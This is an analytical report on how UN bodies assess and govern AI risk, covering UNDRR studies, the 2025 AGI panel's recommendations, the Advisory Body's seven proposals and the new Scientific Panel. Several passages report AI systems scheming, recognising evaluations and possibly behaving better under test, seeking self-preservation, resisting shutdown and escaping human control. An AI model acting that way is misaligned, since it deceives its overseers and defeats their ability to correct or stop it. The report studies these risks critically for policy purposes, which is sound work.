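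For hazards that nobody can measure well, UNDRR suggests managing risk step by step, by trying an intervention, observing the result and adjusting. It excludes parts of a system where a single error could be catastrophic. Trial and error is a sensible way to improve an AI system that schedules hospital appointments, but it should not be how operators find out whether they can shut down a much more powerful system.

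The most helpful difference is that identifiable companies make AI. UNDRR describes assigning liability for systemic risk as almost intractable, and in 2019 it judged that no one could yet attribute the losses from any particular event to human-caused climate change. With AI, investigators can often establish who developed a model and who decided to use it, even if they cannot explain why it failed. Governments can also require tests before a model's release, which is not possible with a natural hazard such as a hurricane.

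The best precedents here come from industry. In 2010, the explosion at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and released about 5 million barrels of oil. Investigators found that staff had disregarded operating guidelines and neglected maintenance, and that incentives had favoured productivity over protection. A regulator could look for the same failures at an AI company. Another idea, from financial regulation, is a tax on banks that are too central to the financial system, which would discourage everyone from depending on the same few. A similar charge on AI providers might reduce shared dependence, but it could also penalise a company for having the most reliable product.

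All of this requires information that companies may not want to share. UNDRR found that operators of hazardous installations tend to avoid disclosing accidents and near misses, and that regulators in many countries do not know how many such installations exist or where they are. The equivalent of that missing inventory for AI would be a register of which hospitals, banks and power grids rely on which models. Officials can map a floodplain by surveying the land, but to compile this register they would need the companies and their customers to report what they use.

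## UN-linked studies of AI as an existential risk

UNDRR published two studies in 2023 that treat AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe or even human extinction, although a permanent loss of control over AI might not count as a hazard under UNDRR's conditions. In 2025 a panel of AI specialists wrote a third study for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents who cannot make decisions for the UN. Governments did not negotiate any of the three studies.

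### Two studies from the disaster office

UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) is a 61-page study of biotechnology and AI. It argues mainly that technology is making a worst-case global disaster increasingly likely. According to the study, the risks of new technologies used to be small compared with their benefits, but "that is no longer the case". These claims go well beyond the treatment of AI in UNDRR's Global Assessment Reports.

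The study also places existential risk within the scope of the Sendai Framework. If that is right, UNDRR can work on extreme AI risks without a new mandate from governments. UNDRR filed the study among the submissions to the framework's midterm review. Its lead author, Maxime Stauffer, heads the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Switzerland. According to IRDR, a disaster research programme, he told disaster researchers in a presentation of the study that technology may create new and extreme hazards in the long term. The remedy in the study's subtitle is "risk-informed development", which means considering such dangers when deciding what to build and fund.

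Stauffer was also the first author of the second study, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). This September 2023 briefing note examines which known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. Two of the seven authors worked at the Simon Institute, two at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and one each at UNDRR, the International Science Council and University College London. The Simon Institute paid for the literature review and the survey.

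Neither study is an official UN position, but UNDRR published both, and one of its staff co-wrote the briefing note. The note's disclaimer covers borders, country names and commercial products, so it neither endorses the argument nor distances UNDRR from it. Both studies are best read as their authors' views, which UNDRR considered worth publishing.

### Which hazards could escalate?

Stauffer and colleagues define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population or changes humanity's future course, but still allows recovery. An existential catastrophe does not allow recovery. The researchers admit that the 10% threshold, about 800 million deaths, is arbitrary. By comparison, COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people.

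The researchers then surveyed experts from groups linked to UNDRR about the 302 hazards on its list at the time, and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents with an opinion who thought it could escalate to a catastrophe. All 26 respondents with an opinion on international armed conflict thought it could, compared with 38 of 77 (49%) for flash floods.

The ten hazards with the highest agreement were volcanic gases and aerosols, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict.

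The note calls these the "most reported" hazards, but more people named flash floods than war. It ranks hazards by the percentage of yes answers, not by the number, and a hazard needed only five responses to qualify. Five yes answers out of five would therefore rank above 57 out of 60. Even if the five people were a random sample, their unanimous answers would be compatible with only about 55% agreement in the wider population.

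This may explain why algal blooms appear alongside nuclear winter. The note describes blooms that kill fish, poison seafood and threaten food supplies, which is serious but far short of 800 million deaths. For nuclear winter, it cites research suggesting that up to 5 billion people could starve.

AI was not among the 302 hazards, so respondents could not rate it. Some named AI and climate change as drivers of risk missing from the list, though the authors did not publish how many. The authors included both as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. Their literature review also supported including AI, but it covered publications that explicitly mention global catastrophic or existential risk. AI is one of the main subjects of that literature, so finding it there is weak evidence that it belongs among the worst dangers.

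### How AI might lead to catastrophe

In most of the note's scenarios, AI makes another danger worse. Someone could use AI to design a deadlier pathogen, which could cause a pandemic. Governments could rely on AI in a crisis and escalate a conflict by mistake, or a monitoring system could miss the first signs of an outbreak. None of these scenarios requires an AI system with aims of its own, and disaster specialists already study the resulting hazards.

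The note also describes a more direct route, in which a system may pursue something its developers did not intend because they conveyed their goals imperfectly. More advanced systems might learn to improve themselves or try to preserve themselves. The danger would be greatest if they controlled significant resources, critical infrastructure and military systems.

This argument needs much more support for how an AI system would gain such control and why people could not take it back. Stauffer and colleagues cite only the earlier study that Stauffer led for the claim that AI is an existential risk in itself. Still, limiting how AI systems gain control is a useful way to intervene. Electricity companies decide whether an AI system may run a grid unsupervised, and a government can restrict that without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

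Most of the recommendations apply to catastrophes in general. One is for governments to give priority to the hazards that could escalate furthest, not only to the most frequent ones. Another is to look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could stop a disaster from growing. A third is for central parts of government to take responsibility for these risks instead of leaving them to disaster agencies. This matters particularly for AI, because a disaster agency usually cannot make a company delay a new model.

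They also warn that rules tend to lag behind research. In 2011, two groups separately made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible among mammals, which set off a debate about how to govern such work. A similar delay would be more dangerous with AI if a system could spread or cause harm before people had agreed who was responsible for stopping it.

UNDRR followed up with a Global Risk Dialogue, which had one session on the note's findings and another on governance. The note also suggested that its findings could inform the next revision of the hazard list, but the 2025 version still does not include AI.

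### The panel on artificial general intelligence

The Council of Presidents, founded in 1992, called for a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at its 2024 annual meeting in Seoul. AGI usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on David Wood's blog dw2, reproduces much of the panel's report and its instructions.

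Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a network for research on the future, chaired the nine-member panel. The other members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Chinese AI governance expert Lan Xue, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and organisations that study existential risk.

The Council settled some of the panel's conclusions in advance. According to the Millennium Project's *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025), a Portuguese translation of the full report, the Council instructed the panel to stress the urgency of the issue and to focus on AGI that did not yet exist. In the same instructions, it described a special session of the General Assembly as the fastest, most effective and cheapest way to start a global debate. The panel went on to call for urgent action and a special session. Its members may well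 have held those views already, but the report does not show that they compared a special session with other options.

The panel warned of six outcomes:

- irreversible loss of human oversight
- new weapons of mass destruction
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- extreme concentration of power and global inequality
- existential catastrophe
- loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI could bring

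The panel argued that AGI could develop its own objectives and seek power to achieve them. It added that leading developers had no workable plan for preventing this with high confidence.

As evidence, the panel cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, and research on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It also cited a 2024 study of whether leading models can scheme, meaning covertly pursue a goal, and tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often recognised that it was being evaluated.

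These findings support the early steps of the argument better than the last one. A model that deceives people in a test shows that its developers do not fully control its behaviour, but not that a more capable successor could defeat a determined effort to shut it down. The panel gave no probabilities for its outcomes. All nine members believed that AGI could arrive by 2030, but they were not a representative sample of experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

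The meaning of AGI has also shifted. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council, divides AGI into three stages. The first is close to the 2025 report's definition, and Glenn notes that some people think AI has already reached it. The second is an AI that can rewrite its own code and keep improving itself, and he warns that without regulation it might be impossible to turn off. A treaty based on the 2025 definition could therefore cover AI already in use, although the danger that most worries Glenn begins at a later stage.

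### What the panel proposed, and what happened next

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four proposals. A global observatory would follow research and warn governments of security problems. An international system would certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would set out red lines for development and levels of risk, with measures ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities. The fourth proposal was to study whether to create a UN agency for AGI, an idea similar to one the Advisory Body had discussed in 2024. The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but acknowledged that AGI would be far harder to govern than nuclear energy.

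The observatory is the easiest of these to defend, because governments need reliable information about AI whether or not AGI is close. Certification is much harder to defend. Inspectors would have to verify that a system shares human values and does not deceive people, but the panel's own evidence suggests that models can detect when they are being tested. If models behave better when they detect a test, a certificate could give people misplaced confidence in a system.

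The convention could also come too late, because the panel expected that AGI might arrive within five years and that international rules would take years to establish. A framework convention helps because governments can agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later, but the aims alone would not stop a dangerous system.

The panel sent the report to the President of the General Assembly and made it public on 28 May 2025, according to the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* attributed the report's warning to the United Nations as a whole, although it came from nine independent experts advising former officials.

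Later that year, the report was one of the topics at a dinner the Council held for the new Assembly President, Annalena Baerbock, according to Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025). Panel members also lobbied diplomats at the UN in September, and Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that arrangements were under way to brief member states. In May 2026, his slides for the Council still listed a special session only as an item for discussion.

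Under the UN Charter, a special session of the General Assembly requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of member states. The Assembly's current and former presidents cannot call one on their own, so the panel has to persuade governments, many of which have other priorities for AI.

### Present harms or future catastrophe?

Some resistance to the panel's approach has come from other experts advising the UN. Glenn's 2026 slides quote Bengio, by then a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, as writing that its members were "much more worried about current harms". Their concerns included inequality, human rights, the environment, the concentration of power and the problems of the global South. Bengio described pushback against more hypothetical risks, and expected the Scientific Panel to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might result. Both academics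 and members with industry ties objected, so commercial interests cannot explain all of the resistance.

This is one side's account, passed on by a campaigner for more work on AGI, but the Scientific Panel's first report partly supports it. UN News' *The science is here* (2026) lists seven domains, none of them devoted to AGI. However, the report discusses the control of highly autonomous AI, and the United Nations reported that the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks "to our species".

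Governments showed a similar difference in September 2025. One speaker at a Security Council meeting warned about loss of human control, according to the UN's record. The next day, the General Assembly concentrated on AI's social, economic and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The focus differed partly because the Security Council deals with threats to peace. But poorer countries also have the most votes in the Assembly, and the AGI panel wanted its special session there.

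The argument is partly about who decides which dangers matter. Cremer and Kemp (2022), in *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk*, agree that studying global catastrophes is vital, but argue that the field's methods are not yet good enough and could even increase harm, partly because a threat to all humanity can be used to justify exceptional measures. *Democratising Risk*, a later book version of their paper, adds that the field's most influential approach does not represent most people's values and serves the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

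*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review that UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned as background for the 2023 briefing note, gives some support to the complaint about representation. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8% of the academic publications it found, compared with 3.6% for Southern and Southeast Asia and 1.1% for Africa. It found no institution in Asia or Africa that focuses explicitly on these risks. The search covered only publications in English, which probably exaggerates the imbalance. However, the AGI panel had a similar gap, with members from Brazil, Costa Rica and China but none from Africa or South Asia.

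The three studies also come from a small network of people. Stauffer led both UNDRR studies, and two people who co-wrote the briefing note work at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which employs José Jaime Villalobos, another member of the AGI panel. The studies' arguments may still be right, but their agreement should not count as three independent confirmations.

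Supporters of the existential framing reply that prevention has to come before proof of the risk. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports Russell's argument that people must solve the problem of controlling AGI before they build it. If a loss of control were permanent, nobody could learn from it to design better rules. Stauffer and colleagues argue similarly that governments plan for known and historical disasters, which leaves them exposed to new ones.

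This argument is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but it does less to show that AI should be a priority. People can imagine many catastrophes that have never happened, and governments cannot prepare equally for all of them. Those who think AI risk deserves particular attention need evidence of the steps that could lead to disaster. Tests in which models resist shutdown provide some. Evidence that companies were giving such models control of important systems without a reliable way to take it back would also help.

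The two sets of concerns also overlap. Concentration of power appears in both the AGI panel's six outcomes and the worries that Bengio attributed to his colleagues. Rules that require companies to report serious AI failures could help with both biased medical software and systems that evade human control. The two sets of concerns compete mainly for resources that cannot serve both, such as a week of the Assembly's time or a place in the Scientific Panel's work programme.

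Poorer countries could be harmed by an AI system that they did not build and could not regulate, so they have their own reasons to care about catastrophic risk. The AGI panel noted that the risks would be global wherever they arose. But it had no members from Africa or South Asia, so it was poorly placed to persuade governments there to prioritize a session on AGI over access to existing AI.

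## From risk assessment to the Advisory Body's proposals

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered an international agency for AI before the AGI panel did. In its final report, published on 19 September 2024, it decided not to recommend one and instead made seven less ambitious proposals. It justified these mainly by gaps in how the world governs AI, and used its survey of experts on AI risk only as supporting evidence. Most of the proposals existed in some form before the survey.

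### The seven proposals

For each proposal, the table lists the problem it addresses, the main support for it in the final report, and the closest idea in the December 2023 interim report.

| Proposal | Problem | Main support | Closest idea in the interim report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Companies know far more about AI than most governments do | No impartial global source of knowledge | Regular expert assessments |
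| Policy dialogue | Most countries are outside the main talks | Count of 118 excluded countries | A UN-endorsed governance framework |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies use key terms differently | Growing number of standards | Common standards |
| Capacity network | Many countries lack trained people | Unequal access to skills and computing | Capacity building |
| Global fund | Many countries cannot pay for AI development | No existing fund of the right size | Shared access to computing and data |
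| Data framework | Training data is scarce or hard to share | Gaps in data and in rules for using it | Shared public data |
| UN AI office | UN agencies work on AI separately | No agency covers AI as a whole | A new coordinating structure |

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI divided the gaps in AI governance into representation, coordination and implementation. Its overview matches each proposal to these gaps, not to particular risks. The UN library's summary of the report also presents the proposals as answers to governance gaps.

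The scientific panel is the proposal most closely connected to risk. It would have 30 to 50 members and an initial term of three to five years. Each year it would report on what AI can do, its opportunities and risks, and where scientists agree or need more research. It could publish extra reports when new risks appeared. But the argument for the panel is based on how little governments know about AI, so it would hold even if AI turned out to be fairly safe.

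The policy dialogue would meet twice a year. Governments would compare their rules, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The cloud outage might count as such an incident, but other governments could wait almost six months to hear about it through the dialogue.

In support of both proposals, the Advisory Body cited the regional differences in its survey, though these were small.

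The Advisory Body cites the growth in AI standards as evidence for a standards exchange. Four international standards bodies together had three AI standards in 2018 and 117 by June 2024, yet terms such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify missing ones, but it would not write any itself.

The next three proposals are about sharing the benefits of AI. The capacity network would connect training centres in different regions and give researchers access to idle computing power. The fund would help to pay for this. The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donations in kind. It knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run, so the lower sum would buy five such runs a year. The Advisory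 Body had smaller models in mind, such as one that could train farmers in their own language. It didn't promise that the fund would let poorer countries compete with the leading laboratories, and five runs a year would not be enough for that.

Companies may also be reluctant to contribute. The Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN development fund, had received only $83,155 from the private sector since 2017.

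The data framework would offer template contracts and common standards on where training data comes from, without creating binding law. Health care is one example of why poorer countries might want such a framework. About half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America, so an AI model trained on those data sets may work less well for patients elsewhere.

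The seventh proposal, a small AI office under the Secretary-General, would support the other new bodies and coordinate the UN's work on AI. In February 2024, a UN survey of 57 of its own entities found 50 documents on AI governance, with no overall strategy behind them. The office would concentrate on civilian uses of AI, although the use of AI in war was the second-greatest worry in the Advisory Body's survey.

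### Who was missing from the talks

The Advisory Body's central figure is 118, the number of the UN's 193 member states that belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. The 118 included 48 of 54 African states and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group.

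This is good evidence that most poorer countries had little part in these talks. The other half of the comparison, that the seven G7 members belonged to all seven initiatives, is less informative. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have belonged to all of them.

The choice of initiatives also matters because the Advisory Body left out regional agreements and the UN's own work, including a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so the 118 countries did have a say in some global statements on AI. Some of the seven initiatives were open to new members, and governments that did not join may have had other priorities.

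Nine of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives were among the world's top 60 AI countries, according to slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Agreements that omit such countries could leave gaps in safety rules. But the count measures only participation, not whether the initiatives made AI safer for their members or which risks the other countries faced because they did not belong.

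### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference printed in the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) allowed the Advisory Body to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency. In its final report, the Advisory Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. According to feedback on the interim report, governments would also first need treaty obligations for an agency to enforce.

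The best-known model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, fits AI poorly. Under its central bargain, countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guaranteeing not to use it for weapons. The Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be inexpensive and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons, which also require specific materials.

That contrast is less sharp for the most advanced AI. The Advisory Body noted that the most advanced systems were becoming more expensive and were arguably the most important to control, and that two countries had half of the world's largest data centres. Inspectors might be able to monitor the few places where companies train the most powerful models, even though they could not find every harmful use of AI.

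The Advisory Body thought an agency might become necessary if the risks grew "more serious, and more concentrated". It suggested three possible thresholds: the prospect of AI that people could not control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

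The thresholds are too vague to trigger action. Almost any advanced AI system could create some "prospect" of humans losing control, and the Advisory Body did not say how to judge when that prospect was serious enough. The Scientific Panel later found that reliable methods of control are lacking. Governments could read this finding as a sign that the first threshold is near, or dismiss it as a concern about future systems.

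They could also come too late. The Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might leave no time to respond. Chemical weapons control, one of the precedents it cited, began with a convention in 1899 and reached a comprehensive treaty only in 1993. To keep the world from being surprised, the Advisory Body proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue. Early warning would help, but governments would then still have to negotiate the treaty and build the agency.

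Jaan Tallinn served on both the Advisory Body and the AGI panel, which proposed in 2025 that the UN study the idea of an agency. He may not have changed his mind about an agency, because the Advisory Body's members did not have to agree with every point in its report.

### What the dates rule out

The survey of experts took place in May 2024, five months after the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, so it cannot have been the origin of the proposals in that report. The interim report proposed seven functions for international governance, including expert assessments modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), compatible national rules, common standards, and shared access to skills, computing and data. It also called for a new structure to coordinate this work.

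According to the interim report, the Advisory Body drew the details from existing research on AI governance and a comparison of nine governance initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services. Concern about risk was part of the background, but the Advisory Body had no ranking of risks to derive its list from.

Government negotiators also had some of the same ideas before the survey. Diplomats presented the first draft of the Global Digital Compact on 5 April 2024, according to IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them*. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* reports that this draft already included proposals for a scientific panel on AI, an annual dialogue on AI governance and a UN office for digital technology. In a later draft, the dialogue became an "International Contact Group on AI Governance",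 according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*.

Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI present the final Compact as taking up several of the body's recommendations. Governments adopted the Compact only three days after the Advisory Body published its final report, so any influence must have come earlier, through the interim report and the briefings it gave governments in January, March and April 2024. The negotiations could also have influenced the Advisory Body, because its members could see what negotiators were prepared to discuss.

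The survey could still have affected the final report, because it closed three days before the Advisory Body's last in-person meeting, in Singapore. Its most likely effect was a new suggestion that the scientific panel survey the world's experts on risk each year to help set the agenda for the policy dialogue. The global fund and the data framework also became separate proposals after the interim report, but the Advisory Body said it paid more attention to data because of feedback from governments, companies and others. A second survey, on the opportunities of AI, ended on 21 August 2024, less than a month before publication, so the Advisory Body probably used it more to illustrate proposals than to shape them.

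The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report listed enforcement, verification and a collective capacity to respond to emergencies, including "off-switches", and estimated that each would take about 36 months to set up. The Advisory Body had also wanted to rate AI models by level of risk. The largest change was that none of these became a recommendation, even though most of the experts surveyed were concerned that harms would grow.

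The Advisory Body's stated reasons for not prioritizing off-switches were the lack of a treaty, a weak case and little political support. Low concern about autonomous AI could also have made off-switches seem less urgent, but the Advisory Body did not give that as a reason.

The proposals also match the experts' priorities poorly. None of the seven specifically addresses damage to information, the experts' greatest worry, although a separate passage calls for common standards for identifying AI-generated content. On armed conflict, the Advisory Body urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, repeating a request by Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Three proposals address the third-ranked worry, unequal control of AI, but the ideas behind them were already in the interim report.

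The Global Risk Report is an even less likely source. The United Nations had planned to publish it before the September 2024 summit, but it came out in July 2025, more than nine months after the Advisory Body had finished. Officials had the survey responses by May 2024 and may have shared early results with the Advisory Body or its secretariat, but the chapters of the Advisory Body's final report do not cite the survey.

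The survey's respondents rated institutions relatively low at identifying AI risks, which would have been good support for the scientific panel. But the Advisory Body had proposed regular scientific assessments in December 2023, two months before the survey began. Both groups noticed the same problem, but the similarity is not evidence that either learned of it from the other.

### The missing disaster research

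The Advisory Body did not cite UNDRR's work on systemic risk. In the chapters of the final report, UNDRR appears only in a list of UN bodies that answered the February 2024 survey and in a chart of documents relevant to AI, which includes the Sendai Framework. The interim report does not mention UNDRR, even among the 11 institutions the Advisory Body had reviewed for lessons.

When the Advisory Body discussed risks to whole systems, it mostly drew on finance. Its final report cited the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system, as a possible model. The interim report had gone further and suggested a "techno-prudential" approach to AI, based on the macro-prudential rules that central banks use to protect the banking system as a whole. Such an approach could identify hospitals and power grids that rely on the same AI model.

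The final report no longer included that idea, so the Advisory Body had no proposal for finding shared dependence on AI. UNDRR's research could have helped it develop one, although the financial version was probably close enough to build on.

### What probably shaped the proposals

Both reports name the IPCC as a model for the scientific panel, and the Advisory Body credited it with giving governments a shared body of knowledge that made climate negotiations easier. The Advisory Body also listed UN panels on atomic radiation and biodiversity as precedents. It did not want to copy any of these panels exactly, because AI changes faster than the subjects they study.

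The exclusion of poorer countries explains the dialogue and the three capacity proposals better than the surveys do. Combining them also makes political sense, because developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly and many would have little reason to support new rules for a technology they could not afford to develop. Training and computing power give them something to gain from cooperation.

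Rivalry between states helps explain why the Advisory Body wanted a UN forum and why it gave the forum so little power. China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in 2023 but did not join the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A permanent UN forum would keep rivals talking even when they disagreed about a particular text. But rivals are unlikely to let each other's inspectors examine valuable technology, so a forum that asked for inspections from the start might never have met.

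The Advisory Body probably chose among ideas based on feasibility. It wrote that it had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which favoured a small office over an agency and voluntary reports over compulsory ones. These four influences appear in the Advisory Body's own reasoning, whereas the argument for the survey's influence depends mostly on the resemblance between the survey and the proposals. The seven proposals would probably have been much the same without the survey.

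### Too weak, or one body too many?

Several organisations wanted more than the Advisory Body proposed in its interim report, and asked for an institution with "muscle and teeth" that could do more than coordinate. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, similarly criticised the first draft of the Global Digital Compact for lacking a way to hold states accountable for their digital conduct.

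Inequality is another reason to doubt that voluntary coordination will work. Tech Policy Press' *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity* argues that an incoherent patchwork of rules greatly favours powerful actors and the countries that started early. If so, those who benefit from the patchwork have the least reason to replace it, and twice-yearly discussions are unlikely to persuade them to do so.

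The Advisory Body replied that a light network could start quickly and gain authority later if the risks grew. This is a good answer on enforcement, because inspectors would have nothing to enforce without a treaty. It is less convincing on emergencies, because governments do not need a treaty to name an official who can be reached when an AI failure crosses a border. In the cloud outage, a list of such officials would help more than a meeting months later, but the Advisory Body left emergency coordination to a possible future agency.

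The United States government, by contrast, called proposals for new panels, funds or partnerships premature in its feedback, which appears after the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report on the Digital Watch website. It wanted existing agencies to deal with AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization for food security and the World Meteorological Organization for weather forecasting. It also warned against duplicating the work of standards bodies and asked the Advisory Body to make clear that it was not recommending action in the coming UN negotiations.

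The Advisory Body made several concessions on duplication. Its final report says that the UN would not write more standards, that the scientific panel would build on work by the OECD and others, and that the AI office would use existing UN staff where possible. The Advisory Body also replied that specialised agencies could not cover AI as a whole. Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) is sympathetic to a coordinating role for the UN, though the organisation had supported the Advisory Body's members throughout their work.

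The American approach suits many individual uses of AI. Meteorologists, for example, are better placed than a general AI office to judge whether a forecasting model works. But if specialised agencies each approved the same underlying model for their own field, they could overlook their shared dependence on it. Somebody would have to compare their findings, and the proposed office could do that if the agencies told it which models they used.

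The United States also doubted that the IPCC was a suitable model. It argued that climate science had already reached some consensus when the IPCC began, while AI researchers disagreed even about what counted as evidence, so a panel's conclusions would reflect whichever experts the UN had chosen. This would be a serious problem for a panel that had to give a single verdict on AI risk, but less so for the one the Advisory Body proposed, which would also report uncertainties and questions that need more research. A government deciding whether to let an AI system run its power grid would benefit from knowing that experts disagree about whether people could regain control of it.

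## What governments adopted: the scientific panel and the global dialogue

Heads of state and government adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. Only two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, survived in recognisable form. Governments settled the details of both in a 2025 resolution, appointed the panel's members in February 2026 and held the first dialogue that July. Neither body can compel a state or company to act, and neither may deal with military AI.

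### What the Compact kept

The table compares each proposal with what governments agreed to. The details in the first two rows come from the 2025 resolution, and the rest from the Compact.

| Advisory Body's proposal | What governments adopted |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel of 30 to 50 members | Panel of 40 members that reports once a year |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days |
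| Standards exchange | Call for standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity network | Promise to use existing UN and other programmes |
| Global fund | Request for voluntary financing options |
| Data framework | Working group on data governance in general |
| UN AI office | UN office for all digital technology |

The fund has moved slowly. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) still described it as a proposal by the Secretary-General. The office, however, now exists as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. It replaced the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which had run the Pulse Check, and it coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat.

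Governments wrote little about risk in the Compact. They called for a "risk-based" approach to governing AI and promised to identify and reduce risks and to ensure human oversight, but they set no limits on what companies may build and named no level of danger that would require action. They also recognised that emerging technologies create "new possibilities" as well as "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". The Scientific Panel's first report quoted that sentence only as far as "new possibilities", leaving out the risks. This was probably careless editing, because the Panel discusses risks at length elsewhere.

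### The 2025 resolution

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly set the rules for the scientific panel and the global dialogue in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted them without a vote, according to its official record.

The Scientific Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General draws up a list after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints the people on it. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Donations to the Panel must be public.

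The Panel's main duty is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel could report that a common safeguard fails in most tests, but it could not tell governments to ban the systems that rely on that safeguard. It can also publish briefs on single topics. The Panel reviews existing research and has no power to test AI systems or demand data from companies.

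Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the Panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to be more involved in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Under the compromise resolution, the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominations, and the Panel's co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year, but governments do not approve the text of the reports. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives them more reason to accept its findings but also a chance to soften them.

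The word "risks" occurs once in the resolution, in the description of the Panel's work. Governments gave the Global Dialogue seven topics, including safe and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights and human oversight, but the Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI contribute to development and to close digital divides. The topics do not include the sharing of AI incidents, which the Advisory Body had wanted, though governments can still describe incidents when they speak.

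Negotiators made the exclusion of military AI stricter with each draft. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. The third draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, dated 17 July, extended it to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. The final text is almost identical.

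The Panel therefore cannot assess the use of AI in war, one of the greatest worries in the Pulse Check. Governments agreed in the Pact for the Future to keep assessing the risks of military AI, but they have not given that job to a scientific body.

The boundary is also hard to draw because armies and companies can use the same models. The Panel's first report describes how a model from the AI company Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw could have let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The Panel could discuss this finding as a civilian security issue, although it would interest military hackers just as much. The Panel was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons, where it treated any misuse concerning the military domain as outside its mandate.

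### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the vote. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

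The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

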